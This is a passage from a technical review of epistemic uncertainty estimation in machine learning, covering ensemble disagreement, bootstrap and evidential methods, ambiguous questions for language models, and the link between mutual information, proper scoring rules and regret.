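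An ensemble that sampled the posterior would estimate the mutual information correctly. Half its members would give red a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. But each member would have an average loss of 1.204 nats over all the boxes, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5. Training to reduce the loss therefore removes the disagreement that the estimate depends on.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

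- The networks can represent the best possible prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low expected loss.
- Training approaches that prediction for almost every seed as the training time grows.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

If every ensemble member approaches the same prediction, any measure of their disagreement approaches zero. But the true mutual information depends only on the problem, so training does not change it.

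Young tested this on the noisy two-button problem with ensembles of eight small networks, repeating the experiment ten times. After 10 training steps the average estimate was 0.231 nats, and after 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value. The early estimate reflected the random starting weights, so it was closer to the true value only by accident.

The collapse does not harm the forecast. The averaged prediction is the best one available, and its total entropy of 0.693 nats is correct. But the ensemble wrongly counts all of that uncertainty as aleatoric, so someone who used the estimated mutual information to decide whether to press the right button would see no reason to press it.

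### When disagreement comes from the starting weights

Theorem 6 covers linear models with more weights than training examples, which can fit the data in infinitely many ways. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with x = (1, 0) and an outcome of 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the error for this example. For a new input (1, 1), each model in an ensemble predicts 3 plus its own starting value of w₂. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the predictions is α².

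In general, if w₀ ~ N(0, α²I) and the data contain no noise, the ensemble's variance at an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. A Bayesian who gives each weight a prior standard deviation of τ has a variance of τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it reports a hundredth of the correct variance, and with α = 10 it reports a hundred times too much.

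In Young's experiment, models with 60 weights learned from 20 examples. The variance of ensembles of 256 models followed the formula with a median error of 1.9%, over starting scales that varied by a factor of about 300. The variance matched the Bayesian variance only where α equalled τ.

Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. For Theorem 6, this conclusion is too strong if the score only has to rank inputs. The ensemble's variance and the Bayesian variance both contain the factor ‖Px‖², so they rank inputs the same way for any α. The ranking is enough to choose the next example to label, but not to set a threshold in nats or to compare the epistemic part with the noise. The agreement also depends on the Bayesian prior treating all weights alike. Young notes from earlier work that an ensemble can sample the posterior exactly if its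 starting weights come from the prior and training keeps the networks anchored to them.

Neither theorem gives a formula for the disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble. Such ensembles train on one dataset, as in Theorem 6, but they are not linear, their training often stops before they fit the data perfectly, and their designers tune the starting scale. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far their disagreement departs from mutual information.

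### A frequentist defence of ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. They begin by working out what mutual information should be when there are many training examples. Let pₖ be the true probability of label k, and let gₖ be the vector of its derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Let F be the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply one example distinguishes neighbouring parameter settings. For n examples,

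I ≈ (1/2n) Σ gₖᵀF⁻¹gₖ / pₖ nats,

with the sum running over all labels. The term gₖᵀF⁻¹gₖ/n is approximately the variance of the predicted probability of label k. Mutual information is therefore half the sum of these variances, each divided by the label's probability, which is nearly the formula that Toure and Stephens use as an approximation.

We can check this with the coin, whose only parameter is θ, the probability of heads. The derivatives of the probabilities of heads and tails are 1 and −1, and the Fisher information of one toss is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The sum is therefore θ(1 − θ)/θ + θ(1 − θ)/(1 − θ) = 1, so mutual information is about 1/(2n) nats whatever the coin's bias. For 100 tosses that is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, which matches the exact value after 52 heads and 48 tails.

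The expansion suggests a way to estimate mutual information without a posterior. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, imitates collecting new datasets by randomly reweighting the existing examples. Jain and Bates train a model on each reweighted dataset and apply the usual formula to the resulting predictions. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In a small logistic regression, the bootstrap estimates closely matched those from posterior samples.

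With neural networks, predictions also depend on the seed. Jain and Bates therefore train several networks with different seeds on every reweighted dataset and split the bootstrap estimate into two parts:

I_boot = I_data + I_seed.

I_seed is the disagreement among networks trained on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. I_data is the disagreement that remains between datasets after averaging the predictions of the networks trained on each one. A deep ensemble estimates only I_seed, because its members all train on the same data.

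They compared the parts on four tasks. Two used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, one used 900 training images of skin lesions, and one used news articles. The first two numeric columns below are slopes of lines fitted through the origin, so they compare typical sizes across test examples.

| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
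|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The seed part was larger than the data part in every task, and the deep ensemble reproduced it well. Even with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the data part was about a fifth as large as the seed part. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets.

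The measurements are convincing, but they don't justify that conclusion. The proof assumes that the data identify a single best parameter setting and that training comes very close to it. Under those assumptions the seed hardly matters, so nearly all of the mutual information is in the data part. In the experiments most of it was in the seed part, so the proof does not apply to those networks. The theorem therefore supports the data part, which deep ensembles leave out. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions about the model and its parameters look doubtful for deep networks. Rügamer's interchangeable neurons, for instance, violate the assumption that there is a single best parameter setting.

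They also suggest that people who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. A larger ensemble gives a steadier average prediction, but its members disagree with one another as much as before, so the epistemic score would not reflect the improvement.

### Retraining on many datasets

Jiménez and colleagues checked the estimates against the actual variation among trained networks, using regression and variance instead of mutual information. For the rapidly oscillating curve on which their ensemble's noise estimate had included its own error, they generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, with different seeds. The reference is the variance across all 200 networks, which includes the effects of both the seed and which dataset was drawn.

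The table gives average epistemic variances for two sizes of training set. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior over weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is designed to draw samples from that posterior.

| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (retrained networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
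| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 data points, the deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ensemble leaving out variation between datasets, and its estimates were much closer to a reference that counted only the variation between seeds. Training each member on a resample of the data did not fix this, because resampling can only reuse the points in one dataset.

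Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods fell systematically below the reference, but the averages in the table contradict this. The estimate from variational inference was too high with 100 points, and the one from the Laplace approximation was about a hundred times too high. They say the values were high because these methods had failed to learn the curve. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is therefore reasonable for deep ensembles but unsafe for some Bayesian approximations.

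They repeated the comparison on the task of predicting how long New York taxi trips take. They divided 1.2 million trip records into 100 datasets and trained five networks on each. The average reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds, and a deep ensemble estimated 0.0083. The ensemble underestimated the variance for about 80% of trips according to the paper's text, though a figure caption implies 70%. As in Jain and Bates's classification tasks, most of the variance came from training randomness, which was the part the ensemble measured.

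Even the reference leaves out bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over every dataset and seed. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, makes predictions vary less but can make all of them wrong in the same direction. With 100 points, the deep ensemble's average bias was 0.147. The square of this is 0.022, three times the ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance. Such an error would not show up as disagreement between networks, however many times they were retrained with the same method. With more data, the reference variance fell even in the region where the predictions were still far from the curve.

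The reference describes how much predictions would change if someone repeated the whole study with new data, whereas a Bayesian posterior describes what to believe after seeing one dataset. Jain and Bates's theorem connects the two for large datasets and well-behaved models, but the experiments with 100 points satisfy neither condition. A method that falls below the reference therefore misses real variation in its predictions, but it may not miss the same amount of posterior uncertainty.

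### Networks that output a second-order distribution

Evidential deep learning trains one network instead of several. The network outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution, usually a Dirichlet distribution, over possible label probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the usual training does not push the network towards a distribution that faithfully represents its epistemic uncertainty.

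The training data contain labels, not the true probabilities, so the loss has to compare Q with a label. If the loss scores the average prediction, every Q with the same average gets the same loss. For example, when the true probability of heads is 0.7, a Q concentrated at 0.7 gets the same loss as one split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. If the loss instead scores each prediction in Q separately and averages the results, the concentrated Q has an expected loss of 0.611 nats and the split one 0.729 nats. The network then minimizes its expected loss by eliminating all spread, even when it has seen very few examples.

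Designers therefore add a penalty to keep Q wide, and the penalty's strength helps determine the epistemic score. According to Jiménez and colleagues, later analyses confirmed that regularisation tightly controls these scores, so they have at best a relative meaning. In their own test of an evidential regression method, the average epistemic variance rose from 0.003 to 0.013 when the training set grew from 100 to 500 points, while the reference fell from 0.041 to 0.013.

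Young describes Theorem 5 as complementary to this result. The loss for evidential networks fails to reward a faithful second-order distribution, whereas the loss for ensembles correctly rewards each network's first-order prediction. The ensemble loses the information about epistemic uncertainty because all the networks learn the same prediction.

### The same formula with the opposite name

Language models are so expensive to train that few people can afford a deep ensemble of them. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) uses a single model instead. It generates several clarifications of an ambiguous question, gets the model's answers under each, and measures how much the answers differ.

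The answer to "Which rock is the most common in the Earth's crust?" is granite for the continental crust and mafic rock (dark rock rich in iron and magnesium) for the oceanic crust. If a model is certain of the right answer once it knows which crust is meant, and both readings are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit, as it is for two networks that are each certain of a different label. This bit is epistemic in the case of the networks, but *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* counts it as aleatoric in the case of the question, because the model's knowledge stays the same and only the question's meaning varies. The paper counts the entropy that remains after clarification as epistemic.

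Both uses are consistent with the mathematics. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable would reduce uncertainty about the label, and the modeller chooses whether that variable is a network's weights or a user's intention. When it is the user's intention, "aleatoric" is a poor name if it means uncertainty that nobody can remove, since a single follow-up question would remove it.

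### Questions with several right answers

Some ambiguity remains however carefully one words the question. For example, a request for a drug to treat type 2 diabetes has several correct answers, some more common than others. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) examines how estimators behave in such cases. It groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one, and compares the model's distribution p over these groups with a true distribution p*. The noise is H(p*), and the true epistemic uncertainty is the divergence D(p*‖p), the extra loss from using p instead of p*.

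If only one answer is right, the divergence, or extra loss, is −log p(correct answer), so a high entropy guarantees some extra loss. For example, if a prediction over two possible answers has an entropy of 1 bit, each answer has a probability of one half, and the extra loss is 1 bit whichever is right. Mutual information cannot exceed the total entropy, so a high value gives a similar guarantee. With two possible answers and a mutual information of 0.531 bits, the averaged prediction gives neither answer a probability above 88%, so the extra loss is at least 0.18 bits.

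Low entropy gives only a probable guarantee, because a confident model may be wrong. But a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong very often. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 nats and the model gives one answer a probability of at least 99% in four fifths of its predictions. Each confident mistake adds at least 4.6 nats to the total loss, so at most 0.2/(4.6 × 0.8), or about 5%, of the confident predictions can be mistakes. Tomov and colleagues add that when a question has one right answer, the accurate members of an ensemble each have almost no entropy. Mutual information is then nearly the same as total entropy, so success on such questions does not test whether the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

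These guarantees fail when more than one answer is correct. If each member of an ensemble is certain of a different answer, mutual information is as high as it can be. But if those answers are in fact equally likely, the averaged prediction is exactly right and the true epistemic uncertainty is zero. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no function of the final prediction alone can separate noise from ignorance, because any prediction could be perfectly accurate or badly wrong.

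The ensemble example shows a problem with the formula's input more than with the formula itself. Each member is certain of one answer, so the ensemble gives no weight to the true possibility that the answers are equally likely. A sound learner also doesn't always have small mutual information when its prediction happens to be right. For example, someone with a uniform Q for a fair coin predicts the correct probabilities for the next toss, but only by luck. The proof rules out a guarantee for individual questions but leaves open how well the score works on average.

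To measure that, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They took two existing question sets and estimated p* from how often each answer appears alongside the question's key words in English Wikipedia, using another model to check that the passages state the fact. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, for example, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553. For comparison they used TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having a single answer.

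Their ensemble consisted of three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They also tested several methods that need only one model. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups of answers. Iterative prompting puts a model's earlier answers into its prompt and measures how much they influence the next one. Probes are small networks trained to predict the true epistemic uncertainty from the model's internal activations. The scores below are the probability that an estimator correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the base and instruction-trained versions of all three models.

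| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (three models) | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probes (two-layer networks) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Mutual information was among the best estimators on TriviaQA and the worst of these four on MAQA*, where it did no better than chance. Performance fell steadily as the entropy of p* rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators gave higher uncertainty scores to better predictions.

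*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the questions behind MAQA*, had already found a similar difference between the two sets. Allowing several answers lowered the scores of uncertainty methods more on its own questions than on AmbigQA, where most questions have a single answer once their meaning is clear. Its findings on entropy were less negative, however. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, summarise them as showing that entropy and the consistency of responses remain robust. The tasks differ, because *MAQA* asked models to list all the valid answers at once.

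Two features of Tomov and colleagues' experiment limit what it shows about mutual information. Three models from different companies are a crude substitute for a posterior, and any error they share will look like agreement. The target, a model's divergence from p*, also counts a preference for one valid answer as ignorance. Suppose a model answers the fire-triangle question with "heat" 98% of the time and with each of the other two valid answers 1% of the time. It never gives a wrong answer, but its divergence from p* is about 1.9 nats. A model that gave the right answer a probability of only 15% on a single-answer question would get the same value. Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data, though they found similar frequencies in other text collections.

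### Does knowing about the ambiguity help?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to correct the uncertainty scores instead of replacing them. They trained a small network to predict from an uncertainty score whether a language model's answer is wrong, then added an estimate of the question's ambiguity as a second input. To evaluate the predictions, they let the system decline the questions with the highest predicted risk. On their evaluation metric, 0 means this does no better than declining at random, and 1 means the system declines every question it would get wrong before any it would get right.

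Here are their results for the model Qwen3-14B with one way of adding the signal, which sends ambiguous and unambiguous questions to separate networks:

| Uncertainty score and dataset | No ambiguity signal | Known ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
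| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues compute mutual information by iteratively prompting a single model, so their poor results are not direct evidence against ensembles. They say the results corroborate those of Tomov and colleagues, because this version of mutual information is one that its designers intended to handle ambiguity.

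Predicted ambiguity greatly improves some individual scores, but ambiguity itself may not be the cause. On TriviaQA, the known labels did not improve mutual information's score at all, while the predicted ones nearly tripled it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The predictor also uses uncertainty scores, so its output may contain other information about likely errors. It was weak at identifying ambiguity, with a ranking score of 0.62 on TriviaQA, where 0.5 is chance. The results also call for caution because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the network's settings on the same questions they used to report them.

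Their annotations also complicate the comparison between datasets, because they estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, whereas Tomov and colleagues treated every question as having a single answer.

Measuring ambiguity does not help when a model is confidently wrong about a clear question. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure only whether a model's answers are consistent, so they miss false answers that the model repeats reliably. An ensemble has the same weakness if its members learned the same falsehood.

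## Can mutual information be justified by the loss a prediction incurs?

When a Bayesian model's predictions are scored by logarithmic loss, mutual information equals the expected extra loss from not knowing the true label probabilities. This is the strongest argument for the formula, because it gives the score a definite meaning without appealing to intuitions about ignorance. However, the expectation is calculated from the model's own posterior, so if that posterior is wrong, mutual information can be zero even when the actual extra loss is large.

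### Uncertainty as expected loss

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q that a coin will land heads, and receives a penalty that depends on q and on how the coin lands. With some penalties, the forecaster can expect a lower penalty by reporting a probability they don't believe. If the penalty is the distance between q and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), a forecaster who believes that heads has a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because the expected penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and still 0.30 for reporting 1.

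A proper scoring rule is a loss for which no reported probabilities q give a lower average loss than the forecaster's true probabilities. It is strictly proper if all other reports give a higher average loss. The logarithmic loss, −log q(y) for an observed label y, and the squared loss for the probability of a binary label are both strictly proper.

A loss also yields a measure of uncertainty. Someone who has to act on a belief will choose the action with the lowest expected loss under that belief, and this lowest expected loss can measure the belief's uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues, who credit the idea to the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Philip Dawid, conclude that a decision-maker who has specified a loss does not also have to make an arbitrary choice of uncertainty measure.

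For logarithmic loss, the measure is entropy. If the belief is p and the report is q, the expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The divergence vanishes only when q equals p, so the best report is p itself and the lowest expected loss is H(p).

For squared loss, the measure is variance. If someone predicts a number Y with a single value a, the expected loss is

E[(a − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (a − E[Y])².

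The best prediction is the mean of Y, which leaves an expected loss of Var(Y).

### Mutual information as expected regret

Regret is the extra loss of a prediction compared with the best prediction possible if the true probabilities were known. Suppose that the true label distribution is θ and the model reports its averaged prediction p̄. Under logarithmic loss, three steps lead from regret to mutual information:

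1. The report p̄ has an expected loss of H(θ) + D(θ‖p̄), by the formula above.
2. Someone who knew θ would report it and expect to lose H(θ). The regret of p̄ is therefore D(θ‖p̄).
3. The model does not know θ, but its beliefs about θ are Q. The regret it expects is the average of D(Θ‖p̄) over Q, which is the second form of mutual information.

The expected regret of a report q is I(Y;Θ) + D(p̄‖q), where p̄ is the model's average prediction. This is lowest only when q = p̄, and it then equals the mutual information. Information theorists call this lowest value the minimum excess risk. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) defines it for any loss as the lowest expected loss when the parameters are unknown minus the lowest expected loss when they are known. For logarithmic loss, *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) shows that after n training examples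 it is at most the information that those examples give about the parameters, divided by n.

The same steps work for squared loss. With two labels, the regret of reporting the mean μ when the true probability is θ is (θ − μ)², and its average over Q is the variance of θ. Paplhám and colleagues point out that both correspondences are exact for a Bayesian model.

If two equally credible networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the model predicts their average, (0.5, 0.5). Whichever network is right, the model's expected log loss is 0.531 bits higher than that network's, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Under squared loss, the regret is 0.16 in both cases.

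Wimmer and colleagues found it implausible that a coin known to have two identical sides scores higher than one with a uniform Q. Expected log loss gives a reason for this ranking. The learner predicts heads with probability one half in both cases, but expects learning θ to save 1 bit per toss for the first coin and only 0.28 bits for the second.

### Why location matters under one loss but not another

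Every strictly proper loss comes with a strictly convex function φ, which is minus the expected loss of an honest report. With two labels, the regret of reporting q when the true probability is θ is

B(θ, q) = φ(θ) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(θ − q).

This is a Bregman divergence. On a graph of φ, it is the height of the curve at θ above the tangent at q. The more sharply φ bends between q and θ, the larger the regret. If q is the mean of θ under Q, the last term averages to zero, and the expected regret becomes E[φ(Θ)] − φ(E[Θ]), the measure of disagreement that Alamri and colleagues use.

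For squared loss, the second derivative of φ is 2 everywhere, so an error of 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.01 wherever it occurs. For logarithmic loss in nats, the second derivative is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is 4 at θ = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9, and grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. This difference is why variance satisfies the axiom that shifting a belief should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, while mutual information violates it.

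Regret explains, for example, why two equally weighted hypotheses at 0.8 and 1 give more mutual information than two at 0.4 and 0.6, although both pairs have a variance of 0.01. With the first pair, the model predicts 0.9. This adds 0.152 bits to the expected loss per prediction if the true probability is 1, and 0.064 bits if it is 0.8. The average is 0.108 bits, compared with 0.029 for the second pair.

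Alamri and colleagues turn the comparison of curvatures into exact bounds. With two labels, if every probability in Q lies between ε and 1 − ε, then

2 Var(Θ) ≤ I(Y;Θ) ≤ Var(Θ) / [2ε(1 − ε)] nats.

If every prediction lies between 0.2 and 0.8, mutual information in nats is between 2 and 3.125 times the variance, so the ratio of the two measures can vary across inputs by a factor of at most about 1.6. The choice between them matters mainly for confident predictions, which modern classifiers often make.

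A loss can be sensitive to location without imposing an unlimited penalty for mistakes. Alamri and colleagues give an example from the pseudo-spherical family of losses. Its curvature also grows without limit near 0 and 1, but slowly enough that the divergence stays finite. Someone who wants disagreement about rare labels to count for more can therefore use such a loss and avoid the infinite penalties of logarithmic loss.

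### One principle, several measures

If the loss determines the measure, different losses should give different epistemic scores. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) derive the scores for logarithmic, Brier, spherical and zero-one loss in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*. Brier loss is the squared error summed over all labels. Zero-one loss is 1 when the most probable label is wrong and 0 otherwise.

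Zero-one loss shows how much the choice of loss can matter. Suppose two networks give a tumour a probability of 0.6 and 0.9 of being benign. Their mutual information is 0.091 bits, but under zero-one loss the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because "benign" is the best guess whichever network is right. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 and 0.8, their average still favours "benign", but that is the worse guess if the first network is right, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.1. Hofman and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about the decision rather than about the outcome. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, so its epistemic score can be zero while the networks still disagree about the probabilities.

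Squared error has a similar limitation in regression. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that squared error is proper but not strictly proper for whole distributions. If two networks predict the same mean but very different amounts of noise, their disagreement is zero under squared error but positive under logarithmic loss.

In their 2024 measures, Hofman and colleagues also had the learner draw its prediction at random from Q instead of reporting its average. They considered a random draw more faithful to the learner's beliefs. With logarithmic loss, epistemic uncertainty then becomes the average divergence between two independent draws, known as the expected pairwise divergence.

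Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues (2025), in *From Risk to Uncertainty*, derive both measures from one formula. They split a prediction's expected loss under the true probabilities into the Bayes risk, which even the best prediction would incur, and the excess risk, which is the regret. Because the true probabilities are unknown, they use the posterior Q both to approximate them and to make the prediction. Each can be either a draw from Q or the average over Q, which gives four combinations. The last column shows the results for the networks that return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

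| Substitute for the true probabilities | Prediction | Resulting measure | Value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draw from Q | The average | Mutual information | 0.531 |
| The average | A draw from Q | Reverse mutual information | 0.737 |
| A draw from Q | Another draw from Q | Expected pairwise divergence | 1.268 |
| The average | The average | None | 0 |

The algebra alone gives no reason to prefer any of these, and Kotelevskii and colleagues do not claim that one is always best. Alamri and colleagues object that listing every combination generates measures without showing which one suits a given situation. How the model will be used can decide which measure is suitable. If the user acts on the averaged prediction and regards Q as a belief about the truth, only mutual information describes the expected regret. The pairwise divergence is higher because it includes 0.737 bits of loss that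 the learner could avoid by reporting its average. The pairwise divergence is the right measure for a system that picks one network at random and uses its answer.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier returned to the averaged prediction in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025). They now recommend choosing the loss to suit the task the uncertainty estimate will be used for. This weakens the case for mutual information as a universal measure, since a user who acts only on the most probable label has no particular reason to measure regret under log loss.

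The same approach helps with ambiguous questions. For these, some researchers describe the mutual information between the answer and the question's meaning as aleatoric. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, split the total entropy into three parts. The epistemic part is the usual mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. The specification part is the expected reduction in loss if the user clarified the question. The residual part is the entropy that would remain if both the parameters and the meaning were known. They point out that this residual can be positive even for a model with perfect knowledge, so the earlier work on clarification was wrong to call it epistemic.

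In their tests with language models, the specification part was the best of the three at detecting incomplete questions. Its probability of ranking an incomplete question above a complete one was 0.77 to 0.79 on deliberately damaged questions and 0.60 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. The ordinary aleatoric score did nearly as well on the damaged questions without using any clarifications (0.74 to 0.77), but it was close to chance on AmbigQA.

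### Expected regret is not actual regret

A model's expected regret depends only on its beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a "Bayes-optimal" action is optimal only according to those beliefs, however well or badly they match reality. Paplhám and colleagues therefore distinguish the regret a model expects from the regret it actually incurs. Mutual information is the expected regret, which matches the actual regret on average if the true probabilities occur as often as Q implies, but nothing guarantees that they do.

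Suppose an animal in a blurred photograph has a 10% chance of being a cat and a 90% chance of being a dog, but every network in an ensemble gives a cat 90% and a dog 10%. Mutual information is zero because the networks agree, and their total entropy is 0.469 bits, which happens to equal the true noise. Every uncertainty estimate therefore looks correct even though the prediction is backwards. The expected log loss under the ensemble's prediction is 0.469 bits, but its actual average loss is 3.005 bits, so its true regret is 2.536 bits.

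Alamri and colleagues add the missing error to the decomposition. They reverse the usual evaluation by drawing labels from a network's prediction and measuring how improbable those labels are in reality. If θ* is the true distribution, the average of this loss over all the networks is

D(p̄‖θ*) + I(Y;Θ) + H(Y|Θ)

for logarithmic loss. The first term, which they call grounding, is the distance of the averaged prediction from reality. The second is the disagreement among the networks, and the third is their average entropy. Other strictly proper losses give the same three parts with a different divergence and entropy. The table applies the formula to the photograph.

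| Predictions for cat and dog | Distance from reality (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | True regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks (0.9, 0.1) | 2.536 | 0 | 0.469 | 2.536 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.737 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| All networks (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |

Mutual information equals the true regret in the second row, where the ensemble gives both possibilities equal weight and would have the same regret whichever was true. The first and third rows have identical uncertainty estimates, so no calculation on those estimates could show which ensemble is wrong. Measuring how far an ensemble is from reality requires information from outside the model, such as labels from several experts.

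The meaning of the disagreement also depends on which prediction people use. If a user picks one network at random from the ensemble in the second row, its distance from reality is 1.268 bits on average, which is the 0.737 bits for the averaged prediction plus the 0.531 bits of disagreement. If the user averages the networks instead, the same 0.531 bits become part of the prediction's uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues avoid calling this term epistemic because the formula does not show whether more data would reduce it.

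Alamri and colleagues' distance from reality is regret with the two distributions reversed. Under logarithmic loss, this distance is infinite whenever the model gives some probability to a label that never occurs. If a photograph certainly shows a dog, a model that gives "dog" 99% has a regret of only 0.014 bits but an infinite distance from reality. Alamri and colleagues consider a severe penalty for implausible predictions useful, especially for detecting hallucinations, but ordinary regret is a better guide to the loss a prediction causes its user.

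Regret also requires true probabilities to exist. Kotelevskii and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown a photograph of a pigeon. No split of probability between the two labels is correct, so there is no best prediction to compare the model's prediction with.

An earlier version of their paper, *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), tests this with ensembles of 20 image classifiers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, estimates of excess risk ranked a blurred CIFAR-10 image, which still belongs to one of the original classes, above a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 84% for estimates of Bayes risk. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, were tested on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. Excess risk ranked a house number above a normal image only 74% of the time, compared with 85%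 for Bayes risk. These averages cover several versions of excess risk and are not specific to mutual information. They suggest that a score can estimate regret reasonably well and still detect inputs for which regret has no meaning poorly.

Deep networks also usually only approximate the posterior. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Excess Risk in Variational Inference* (Futami, 2025) connects common epistemic scores to excess risk when a simpler distribution replaces the exact posterior. It also proposes a training objective that optimises the prediction and its epistemic uncertainty together. A better approximation can bring a network closer to computing its expected regret, but it cannot correct a model that is unable to represent the true data distribution.

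### When the model excludes the truth

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches reality. Suppose a machine tosses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time on odd days and 10% of the time on even days. A learner records the date but uses a model with the same probability of heads every day. After enough tosses, the learner becomes certain that this probability is one half. Mutual information falls to zero and conditional entropy rises to 1 bit, although the true noise on any day is only 0.469 bits. The learner's regret remains 0.531 bits per toss, and the conditional entropy includes all of it as noise.

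Allowing the probability to depend on the day will help, but more tosses will not. Alamri and colleagues define the approximation uncertainty gap as the uncertainty of the best prediction a model can make minus the uncertainty of reality. For this learner, the gap is 0.531 bits. A nonzero gap proves that the model is misspecified, but a misspecified model can also have a gap of zero, because its best prediction can have the right entropy and still give the wrong probabilities.

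Their experiment with a curved class boundary shows the same effect. In that experiment, widening a network removed uncertainty that remained after adding more data. They varied the width of each of two hidden layers from 1 to 64 neurons and repeated every setting 100 times. With 20,000 training examples, widening also reduced the networks' distance from reality almost to zero.

With only 200 examples, an intermediate width gave the best predictions. As the networks grew wider, their distance from the true probabilities first fell and then rose, but their entropy kept falling because the widest ones could almost memorise the training set. In one training run, networks of width 2 and width 64 were equally far from the true probabilities, but the narrow one was more uncertain than those probabilities warranted and the wide one was less uncertain. Choosing the network with the lowest entropy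 would have favoured overconfident networks. Comparing logarithmic loss on fresh labels avoids this, because the noise is the same for every network and any difference in average loss is a difference in regret.

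## Which measures have been proposed instead, and what do they fix?

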